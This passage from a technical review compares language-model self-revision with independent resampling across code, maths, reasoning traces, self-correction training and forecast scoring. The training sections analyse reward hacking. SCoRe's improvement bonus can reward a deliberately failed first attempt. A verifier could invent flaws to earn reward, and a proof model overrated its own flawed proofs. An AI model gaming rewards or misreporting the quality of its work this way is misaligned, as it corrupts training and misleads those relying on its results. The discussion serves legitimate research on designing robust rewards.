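Aphale and Singh then added a control that Verma's ladder lacks. They gave the model instructions written for a different type of failure on the same task, which recovered 86.1%, as did one fixed set of instructions per task. The model evidently benefited from general advice about the task, whether or not the advice matched its mistake. Such advice can be written without seeing a failure, and using the fixed instructions from the start, with slightly different wording in the rest of the prompt, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%.

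Advice can also lower recovery. The instructions were to grasp objects at the centre, but a nut-insertion task needed a grip on the rim, and recovery on that task fell from 97.5% with blind resampling to 82.5%. Recovery was lowest, at 21.4%, when the prompt included both the failed program and the instructions and asked the model for an edit. That prompt was also worded differently, so anchoring may not account for the whole drop.

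### Matching the cost when nothing can check the answer

Maths questions usually come without a test suite, so the final answer has to be chosen by a vote among fresh attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared voting with seven ways of prompting a model, matching the total number of tokens the model wrote, including critiques and discarded drafts. It tested general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

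The accuracy of voting depends on the number of votes, so Mirzaei needed a curve of accuracy against tokens used. The model wrote 16 independent solutions to each question. To find the accuracy of four votes, a program drew four of the 16 at random, took their most common answer, and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens the four had used. It did this 200 times and averaged the results. Mirzaei used this procedure for eight numbers of votes between 1 and 16 and joined the resulting points with straight lines. Each method's accuracy could then be compared with that of voting for the same number of tokens.

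For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, voting raises accuracy from 70.1% with one solution (297 tokens) to 80.9% with sixteen (4,749 tokens). Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting, scored 72.0% using 1,784 tokens. That is 1.9 points above one sampled solution but 6.3 points below the 78.3% that voting reaches with the same number of tokens.

Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, testing seven methods on each of four model-benchmark pairs and four methods on each of the two pairs with the 7B model. No method was reliably better than voting. Ten results were reliably worse than voting after a correction for testing several methods at once, and two were still reliably worse after a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons.

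All ten came from three methods in which the model inspects its own output: Self-Refine; Best-of-N, in which the model writes eight solutions and picks one; and a version of Reflexion, which has the model reflect on its answer and try again. These methods fell below the curve in all 18 of their comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparisons share questions and voting samples, and Mirzaei grouped the methods after seeing the results.

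Judging by accuracy, the rewriting methods seem to have mainly wasted tokens. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single solution in which the model always chose its most likely next token. It used about five to six times as many tokens. The Reflexion variant did slightly worse, never beating the single solution and scoring as much as 4 points below it.

Mirzaei had to modify Reflexion because the published version often stopped after the first answer. In that version, the model judges its own answer and retries only if it finds the answer wrong. The 1.5B model approved its first answer on all 300 questions, so it never retried. The method then amounted to generating a single solution with little compute, yet it scored 3.9 points above the curve on GSM8K, a difference within chance. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31%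 of MATH-500 questions. A study that reports only the final accuracy of such a method can't show whether the model revised any answers.

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because voting can use the same eight solutions. The two methods then use identical tokens up to the last step, which is the only difference between them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Model picks one of eight | Most common of the eight |
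|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Majority voting beat the model's own pick in every comparison, though chance could explain the two gaps at 7B. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time, which suggests it chose more from habit than by judging the solutions. The gap narrowed at 7B because that model agreed with the majority more often. When it disagreed and exactly one of the two answers was right, its pick was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500, although there were few such cases.

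The length limit of 1,024 tokens probably favoured voting on MATH-500. A solution cut off before its final answer counts as wrong, but a vote can ignore it. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Best-of-N moved from 2.4 points below the curve to 2.7 points above it. Self-Refine stayed 4.5 points below, a gap that chance could just about explain. These questions are the easier ones, though, so neither set of results is clearly the right one to use.

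### The case for refinement

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) reported the opposite result. In their method, a model writes eight solutions and puts each through four rounds of further reasoning, criticism and correction, and a vote among the refined solutions decides the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.6% on five maths benchmarks with this method, compared with 39.0% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions.

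The refinement method and plain voting used the same number of solutions but different amounts of computation. Each refined solution took 13 calls to the model, so refinement made 104 calls and plain voting made 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets were unequal. Their largest gain, from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, also started from a low score. Mirzaei's instruction-tuned 1.5B model scored 44.1% with one attempt at a sample of the same problems and 55.8% with sixteen votes.

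Several of the same researchers ran the equal-budget test two months later. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) revised each solution until a revision left it unchanged, then replaced it with a fresh attempt, and finally took a vote over all the solutions. With the same number of arithmetic operations, this method tied with plain voting on three of five maths benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two.

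Their most useful finding is that a model's net repair on a benchmark predicted fairly well whether revision or voting would win (a correlation of 0.76). Net repair is the number of repairs minus breakages, as a share of all revisions. The revising method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points where net repair was above 0.25%, and lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. A developer can therefore measure net repair on a small set of questions with known answers before deciding whether to use revision on the rest.

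Some large gains from revision had little to do with reasoning. In two settings with Gemma 4, a small model from Google, revision beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points because it fixed the answers' format. Only about 40% of the initial solutions had the final answer in the box that the scoring program required, compared with nearly all of the revised ones.

The revising method was faster than voting at the same accuracy. It can check a whole block of unchanged text in one step, and on one graphics processor it answered a MATH-500 question in a median of 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 for voting. Voting can match this speed if there is enough hardware to write all the solutions at once.

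Other equal-token comparisons favour refinement. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when it refined its answers in sequence than when the answer was chosen by a vote among independent attempts. The budgets were 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Refinement may have scored higher because splitting a small budget among several attempts leaves each with few tokens for reasoning.

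In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) finds that sequential refinement solved about 49% of problems at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 45% for independent attempts. The model had extra reinforcement learning training, and in each round it received feedback from a check of its previous attempt. Combining the two approaches worked best. Refining a single attempt eventually stopped helping, while separate attempts explored different solutions.

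Combining fresh attempts with revision can also save time without improving accuracy. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compares repeated refinement with a method that writes several drafts at once, summarises them and refines the summary. Both used 442,000 tokens per question on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students. Repeated refinement scored 90.4 and the combined method scored 90.6, but the longest sequence of tokens that the combined method had to generate one after another was 172,000.

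### How far the finding carries to larger models

Fresh attempts also did better when Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. Each model was tested both writing independent programs and working as an agent that could run code, read the errors and debug. The independent programs solved more problems at every budget, whether measured in dollars or in calls.

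Dong and Shigida also derive a way to compare methods that differ in both cost and success rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, a budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^(C/c). The best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

An agent that solves a problem 80% of the time for $1 scores 1.6, while a single attempt that solves it 30% of the time for 10 cents scores 3.6. Ten independent single attempts also cost $1, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%.

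The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that successful attempts can be identified without extra effort. Codeforces meets the second assumption by judging each program, which helps a method that produces dozens of candidates more than one that works towards a single solution. The researchers also tested only one agent program, SWE-agent, which its developers designed for repairing large software projects, where a model has to explore files before it can write anything useful.

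Even in that setting, running code may add less than developers expect. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) finds that agents fixed a similar share of software bugs, at a much lower cost, when they were allowed to run little or no code.

Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both maths and programming when it produced solutions independently than when it produced them in sequence, with earlier ones visible. However, they compared equal numbers of solutions, and the model wrote less reasoning when it could see its earlier work, so each sequential solution probably used fewer tokens. The gap closed when the error messages covered the hidden tests used for scoring as well as the public ones. Good enough feedback seems to be able to outweigh anchoring on earlier answers, but users rarely have the hidden tests.

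| Study | Models | What both sides had equal | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | 1.3B to 7B | Maximum number of attempts | Fresh attempts, with a tie at 7B |
| Mirzaei | 1.5B to 7B | Tokens written | Voting |
| Bilal and colleagues, August | 1.5B to 8B | Number of solutions | Refinement |
| Bilal and colleagues, October | 2B to 9B | Arithmetic operations | Voting or a tie in most settings |
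| *The Sequential Edge* | 30B | Tokens | Refinement |
| *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* | One model with extra training | Tokens | Refinement, and a combination best of all |
| Gu and colleagues | 7B to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number of solutions | Fresh attempts, or a tie with hidden-test errors |
| Dong and Shigida | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Dollars, and separately calls | Fresh attempts |

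There is fairly strong evidence that models of up to about 7B parameters that haven't been trained to revise do better on short programs and maths problems by starting again than by reworking their own answers. Above that size, the equal-compute results are mixed, and the studies differ in too many respects to show whether model size, training or feedback quality makes the difference. The strongest models in the table date from 2025. There appears to be no equal-compute comparison for the leading models of late 2026, though Verma's trend gives some reason to expect that anchoring on a first answer hurts them less.

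Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, and two essays or business plans never will. For open-ended work, the resampling baseline therefore needs another way to choose among fresh attempts, such as a human reader, and the comparison should include the effort of choosing.

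## Revision within a reasoning trace and after training to self-correct

The revisions compared so far were separate drafts. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they reply, do much of their revising inside that chain. An evaluator has to find the drafts within the chain before measuring those revisions.

### Finding the answers inside a trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, numbered the lines of each chain of thought, or trace, and had a second language model list every line that answers the question. The second model may take a trivial last step, such as adding m and n when the question asks for m + n, but it doesn't solve the problem or judge the answer. A program then marks each candidate answer right or wrong and classifies each step from one candidate to the next:

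- confirming, if both are right or the same wrong answer appears twice;
- repairing, if a right answer follows a wrong one;
- breaking, if a wrong answer follows a right one;
- replacing, if a different wrong answer follows a wrong one.

Suppose a model is working out whether 8,633 is prime. It first writes that the number looks prime. It then finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633 and concludes that the number isn't prime. Finally, it repeats the multiplication and reaches the same conclusion. The trace has three candidate answers, with one repairing step and one confirming step between them.

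Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. Over 90% of the steps were confirming, and for most models fewer than 2% were repairing. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The share of steps that repair an answer understates how useful the later text is. Only a step that starts from a wrong answer can repair it, and a model that states a right answer six times adds five confirming steps to the total. Comparing the first candidate answer with the final one avoids both problems.

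| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

These gains are small enough for extraction errors to matter. Human annotators judged 94% of 426 extractions correct. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, the program marks it wrong, and the real answer a few lines later looks like a correction.

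A more direct test is to stop the model at its first candidate answer and make it reply. Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small detector model to spot the candidate. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more errors. This 3.8-point drop is close to the 3.5 points in the table, but the two estimates agree only on average. On AIME 2024, stopping lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, while the extracted answers implied a loss of 0.4. On MATH-500, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while the extracted answers implied a loss of 5.2.

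Some researchers extract candidate answers from a trace by matching phrases such as "the answer is". *Know When to Stop* (2026) does this to find "answer drift", in which a trace reaches the right answer at some point but ends on a wrong one. Drift is a looser measure than counting correct first answers that the model changes to wrong ones, because a model that tried every option of a multiple-choice question would show drift whenever it settled on a wrong one.

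### What a confirming check is worth

A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still justify more confidence in it. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right in 81.2% of cases and its final answer was wrong in 15.3%. Even if the later text never broke a right answer, the probability that an answer is right, given that the model kept it, is at least

81.2 / (81.2 + 15.3) ≈ 84%

Any breakages would raise the figure, because the model would then have kept fewer wrong answers as well. On MATH-500, the same calculation gives a rise in the probability from 92.2% to at least 97%, if the extraction is accurate. On AIME 2024, it gives a minimum rise of only 0.3 points.

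Six confirmations in one trace provide much less evidence than six independent checks, because the model generates each one with its earlier answer in context. Later checks may also be worse. *FoE* (2026) reports that Qwen-8B-thinking reflected 62.5% less often in the last solution of a trace than in the first, and that its reflections became shallower.

Backtracking late in a reasoning trace is a warning sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) finds that traces with early backtracking can still succeed. But backtracking in the final stretch was about six times as likely in wrong traces as in right ones on AIME 2024, and about five times as likely on AIME 2025.

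Counting from the first candidate also misses any earlier checking. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when models checked an intermediate step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. If such a correction comes before the first candidate, Kang and colleagues' method counts it as part of the first answer. This may be common on hard problems, where the first candidate appeared later in the trace and fewer candidates followed it.

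*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) cuts a trace about every 1,000 tokens, makes the model answer 100 times from each cut, and records how often it is right. This measure doesn't depend on candidate answers written in the trace. The paper also cuts at words such as "Wait" to show whether the chance of success rises between one reconsideration and the next. The method takes a lot of compute, and each forced answer can run up to 1,024 tokens, so the model can reason a little more after the cut.

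### Training on traces with more checking

Training on traces full of later checks helps, which is puzzling if those checks repair so little. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set, using 28 million tokens each time. Because longer traces use more tokens, the six-candidate set covered 3,405 questions and the one-candidate set covered 6,754.

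With traces written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points and later repairs 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from repairs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, had a similar effect. It raised the first-answer accuracy of two MiroMind models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but it raised the gain from later text by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

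Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra checks expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. Alternatively, the model may learn to check its work earlier, which would also improve its first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to verify their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, or sometimes better, and with shorter traces. This result fits either explanation.

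Training models on more examples of repair did not make them better at it. Kang and colleagues varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training problems whose trace contained a repair. Each model's accuracy stayed within 1.7 points, and the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one showed no upward trend. One likely reason is that the examples show repairs of another model's mistakes, which may differ from those the trained model makes.

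### Apparent moments of insight

Traces sometimes contain a line such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", followed by a new approach and a right answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these "aha moments" improve accuracy. They used GPT-4o to detect changes of strategy in over a million traces, and 6.3% of the traces contained one. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of traces with a change and 16.4% of traces without one.

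That comparison exaggerates the difference because it pools maths problems and crossword clues with sliding-block puzzles, on which the model changed strategy often and solved almost nothing. On MATH-500 alone, accuracy was 14.4% in traces with a change of strategy and 32.7% in traces without one. Comparing traces on the same problem cut the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of it arose because the model changed strategy more often on harder problems. The rest may arise because the model changes strategy when an attempt is already going badly. Changes of strategy are therefore associated with wrong answers, but these figures don't show that they cause them.

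To test cause and effect, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider every answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 correct ones with wrong ones. These counts imply that it corrected 23% of its wrong answers and lost 23% of its correct ones. At those rates, reconsidering would lower the accuracy of a model that starts above about 50%. The experiment also had no control in which the model made fresh attempts using the same amount of compute.

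The newest models in the study are GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The evidence on R1 is weak because the paper gives its rate of strategy changes as at most 0.25% in one analysis and 4.96% in another. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses a broader definition of self-correction and finds it in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from models trained to reason, compared with 3% to 15% for comparison models, across seven model families. But more self-correction in the text need not mean better revisions. When Weatherhead and colleagues had models rewrite faulty trick questions, the reasoning models improved no more than the others.

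### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Some developers train a model's second attempt directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, SCoRe. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition maths problems on its first attempt and 41.4% when told to correct any errors.

Rewarding a model when its second attempt is right does not necessarily teach it to self-correct, because two strategies earn that reward equally well on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix errors, or it can learn to get the first attempt right and then copy it. In practice, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. Similarly, a model trained to imitate wrong–right and right–right pairs of solutions scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its second attempts fixed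 no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones.

SCoRe discourages copying in two stages. The first rewards right second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the two become less alike. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out penalties, is

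r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

After training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The harm rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the recovery rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Training therefore improved revision mainly by making the model less likely to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

The bonus can also reward a bad first attempt:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward | Reward if α = 2 |
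|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −1 |

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. At such values, a model that could answer correctly on the first attempt gets a higher reward if it answers wrongly and then corrects itself. A penalty for drifting from a reference model limits this incentive. First-attempt accuracy on maths rose by 7.4 points, so those results show no sign of deliberate failure. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, first-attempt accuracy went from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two tasks, while second-attempt accuracy reached 64.6%.

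The gain between attempts is still a poor measure of success, because a weak first attempt inflates it. SCoRe's second attempt beat its own first attempt by 4.4 points, but it beat a model trained only on single attempts, which got 61.8% of the maths problems right first time, by 2.6 points. However, revising 16 SCoRe solutions once each raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for taking a vote among 32 fresh solutions.

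Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, note that their own method creates a similar incentive because it rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the objection is right, and answers again. It earns 1 for a right first answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment. A right final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection's answer were wrong. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a valid correction. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4, the same as one that recovers from two wrong answers, so failing on purpose never earns a higher reward.

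This training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 50.0% to 55.9%, measured after the model faced its own objection. SCoRe reached 53.2%. In a separate test with objections from 17 models, the trained model kept right answers against wrong objections 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But it accepted valid corrections only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%, so the training partly made it more reluctant to change its answer in general.

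*REIN* (2026), which trains a model to reflect and to withhold unreliable answers, reports a similar balance. Its model broke 22 of 2,454 right drafts (0.9%) and repaired 82 of 747 wrong ones (11.0%), a net gain of 1.9 points.

### Alternating solving and verifying

Mathematical proofs need a different reward, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to score proofs as human experts do: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for a flawed one. The verifier could still earn full reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the flaws. A second verifier therefore checked whether the reported flaws were real, and its average rating of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

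The model that writes proofs also tended to call its own work correct when the verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues had it assess each proof and set its reward, for correctly formatted output, to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A flawed proof scores up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaws, and 0 if it gives the proof a perfect score. A deliberately flawed proof therefore never scores higher than a complete one.

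The trained model then revised its proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Average proof quality rose as the limit increased from one attempt to eight, although DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs. With a larger search, human experts gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

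*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives results by round for a similar system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In each round, a model writes or revises 128 proofs per problem, checks them repeatedly, and passes the best proofs and their critiques to the next round. The table shows points out of 210 on 30 problems, as scored by three outside models. The numbers in brackets are how many problems had a proof that the system had accepted.

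| Round | General model | Trained by reinforcement learning | Trained on example proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) |

Older models without such training show no comparable rise. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks after two rounds of Self-Refine and 50.9% after five.

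The Nemotron totals cannot fall, because a problem keeps its points once the system accepts a proof, so they don't measure harm from revision. Each round also adds 128 attempts, which would help even if the critiques were useless. In their closest control, Moshkov and colleagues doubled first-round attempts from 128 to 256 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. This added one accepted problem and 5 points, whereas that model's first round of revision added five problems and 35 points. The control used a looser acceptance rule and started from 13 accepted problems, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the critiques helped.

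At the 2026 IMO, a system combining all three models scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. Three of its four fully correct solutions came from the first round, before any revision.

The search stops when the system accepts a proof, so accepting a wrong one does more harm than rejecting a right one. The competition system therefore required full marks on all 16 of its checks. On 300 test proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Even so, one accepted proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't exist, and the outside models gave it 0. Moshkov and colleagues had each of the three Nemotron models check it eight times, and it got full marks every time.

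## Scoring revised probabilities once outcomes are known

Evaluators can count repairs and breakages when every answer is either right or wrong, but a forecast that moves from 60% to 80% needs a score that reflects both how far it moved and what happened. The Brier score does this, and simple algebra separates the effect of the revision's direction on the score from the effect of its size.

### The gain from one update

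Let p0 be the initial forecast, p1 the revised forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). The update is d = p1 − p0. The gain from revising is the initial Brier score minus the revised one:

gain = (y − p0)² − (y − p1)²

The revised error, y − p1, equals (y − p0) − d. Substituting this and multiplying out gives

gain = 2d(y − p0) − d²

The first term is positive if the forecast moved towards the outcome and negative if it moved away. The second term penalizes every update, whatever its direction.

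Revising a forecast from 0.60 to 0.80 improves its Brier score by 0.12 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.28 if it doesn't. The expected result is an improvement of 0.04 if the event's true chance was 80%, but a loss of 0.04 if it was 60%. The revision breaks even on average when the true chance is 70%, halfway between the two forecasts.

Averaging over many questions requires two quantities. Movement is the mean of d², which measures how much the forecasts changed. The update slope is the mean of d(y − p0) divided by the mean of d², which measures how far outcomes departed from the initial forecasts per unit of update. The average gain is then

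average gain = (2 × update slope − 1) × movement

| Update slope | What the updates were like | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Right direction, too small | More than the movement |
| 1 | Efficient: the right size on average | Equal to the movement |
| Between ½ and 1 | Too large, but helpful | Positive |
| ½ | Twice the right size | Zero |
| Between 0 and ½ | Right direction, but large enough to do harm | Negative |
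| 0 | Noise, unrelated to the outcome | A loss equal to the movement |
| Below 0 | Wrong direction | A loss greater than the movement |

A slope of 1 doesn't mean that the revisions improved the forecasts much. A forecaster who only ever revises by one percentage point can have a slope of 1 and gain almost no accuracy.

### Harmful updates that still hold information

In the following four forecasts, two updates moved towards the outcome and two moved away from it.

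| Initial | Revised | Happened? | d | d(y − p0) | d² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.08 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | No | −0.20 | +0.06 | 0.04 | +0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | No | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Total | | | | +0.04 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The update slope is 0.04 / 0.13, or about 0.31. The revisions made the total score worse by 0.05, so a user choosing one set of forecasts would have done better with the initial ones. However, the slope is above zero, so the updates were in the right direction on balance but too large.

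A user can keep the direction and reduce the size by replacing p1 with p0 + k × d, where k is the fraction of each update to keep. The average gain becomes

(2k × update slope − k²) × movement

This is largest when k equals the update slope, and the gain is then

update slope² × movement

Keeping 31% of each update makes the four forecasts 0.66, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.43, and the total change in score goes from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.012.

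Four cases only illustrate the arithmetic. If the last event had happened, the slope would have been 1.08 instead of 0.31. The gain from rescaling also can't be negative on the questions used to estimate the slope, because a square is never negative, so even random updates appear useful there. On new questions, a user who keeps a fraction k gains

(update slope² − (k − update slope)²) × movement

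where the update slope is now the true one for those questions. Rescaling helps only if the error in the estimated slope is smaller than the slope itself. An evaluator should therefore estimate the slope on one set of questions and measure the gain on another, which also works for simulations on the past records of human forecasters.

### The slope of a fresh attempt

The update slope also applies to plain yes/no answers, if "yes" counts as a probability of 1 and "no" as 0. An unchanged answer contributes nothing to either average. A repair contributes 1 to both, and a breakage contributes 1 only to the movement. The update slope is therefore

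repairs / (repairs + breakages)

Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and broke 159 on BoolQ, which gives a slope of 0.43. Updates with a slope in this range do harm but still contain information.

When a model is resampled, answering a question twice without seeing its first answer, both attempts have the same expected accuracy. The expected gain from replacing one with the other is therefore zero, so the slope must be ½. The same holds for stated probabilities. If a model's stated probability varies randomly around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the movement between two attempts is 0.02 on average. Keeping half of the update averages the two forecasts, which gains ¼ × 0.02 = 0.005 even though the second attempt added no new information.

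To show that reconsidering helped, the evaluator therefore needs more than a gain from rescaling. The rescaled revision must also score better than the average of the initial forecast and a fresh attempt that used the same amount of compute as the revision.

### News and noise in official statistics

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. Statistics offices publish early estimates of national output and revise them for years. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, compared two explanations for the revisions. The early estimate may be an efficient forecast of the final figure, so that the revision reflects news, meaning data that arrived later. Or it may be the final figure plus a measurement error, from a small sample for example, so that the revision removes noise.

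| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Revision and early estimate | Uncorrelated | Correlated |
| Revision and revised figure | Correlated | Uncorrelated |
| Variance of successive estimates | Rises | Falls |

When revisions are news, the variance rises because an efficient forecast leaves out whatever nobody could yet predict, so it varies less than the final figure.

Mankiw and Shapiro examined five successive estimates of growth in US gross national product for 29 quarters between 1975 and 1982. Revisions to real growth were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the estimate made 15 days after a quarter ended and the final one. Most revisions fitted the news pattern. The exception was the small revision to growth in current-price output between the 45th and 75th days, which the previous quarter's growth partly predicted. They caution that predictable revisions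 are hard to detect with so few quarters.

"Noise" here means an error in the initial estimate that the revision removes, as when a model corrects an arithmetic slip in its second draft. A model that changes its forecast after a new poll is responding to news. If the revised figure is exactly right, the update slope is 1 under both explanations, because the update equals the initial error. So the slope measures whether a revision helped, while the update's correlation with the early estimate shows whether the forecaster could have done better from the start. A revision can also add noise, in which case the update correlates with the revised forecast but not with the outcome, and the slope is zero.

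### Regressing errors on revisions

Another test checks whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it:

y − p1 = α + β × d + remainder

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the update, so the updates were too small. If β is negative, the updates overshot. The remaining error is the initial error minus the update, so β is the update slope minus 1. This relation is exact if the updates average zero or the regression omits the constant α.

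Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied this test to professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010 in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2010 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015). They averaged the forecasts across forecasters and found a β of 1.23 (standard error 0.50). That corresponds to an update slope of about 2.2, so the average forecast moved less than half as far as it should have.

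This need not mean that any forecaster was too cautious. Suppose half the forecasters read a report and raise their forecasts by two points, which is the right amount, while the other half haven't seen it. The average forecast rises by only one point, so its slope is 2. In the simplest model that Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider, forecasters update only occasionally, and a slope of 2.2 means they update every 2.2 quarters on average. The same effect can appear when a developer averages the forecasts of several models that have read different news.

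Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by the economist Christopher Crowe, in which using the slope to adjust average forecasts based on their latest revision would have cut squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested individual forecasters by running the regression on 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of US professionals. The average forecast had a positive β in 17 of the series, but individual forecasters had a negative β in 14. The table converts some of the results into update slopes.

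| Quantity forecast | Slope of the average forecast | Slope for individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in current prices | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Federal government consumption | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The typical forecaster overreacted to news about GDP, although the average of all the forecasters underreacted. For federal government consumption, individual revisions seem to have made forecasts worse, since the estimate of 0.41 is below ½, though its standard error of 0.07 leaves some doubt.

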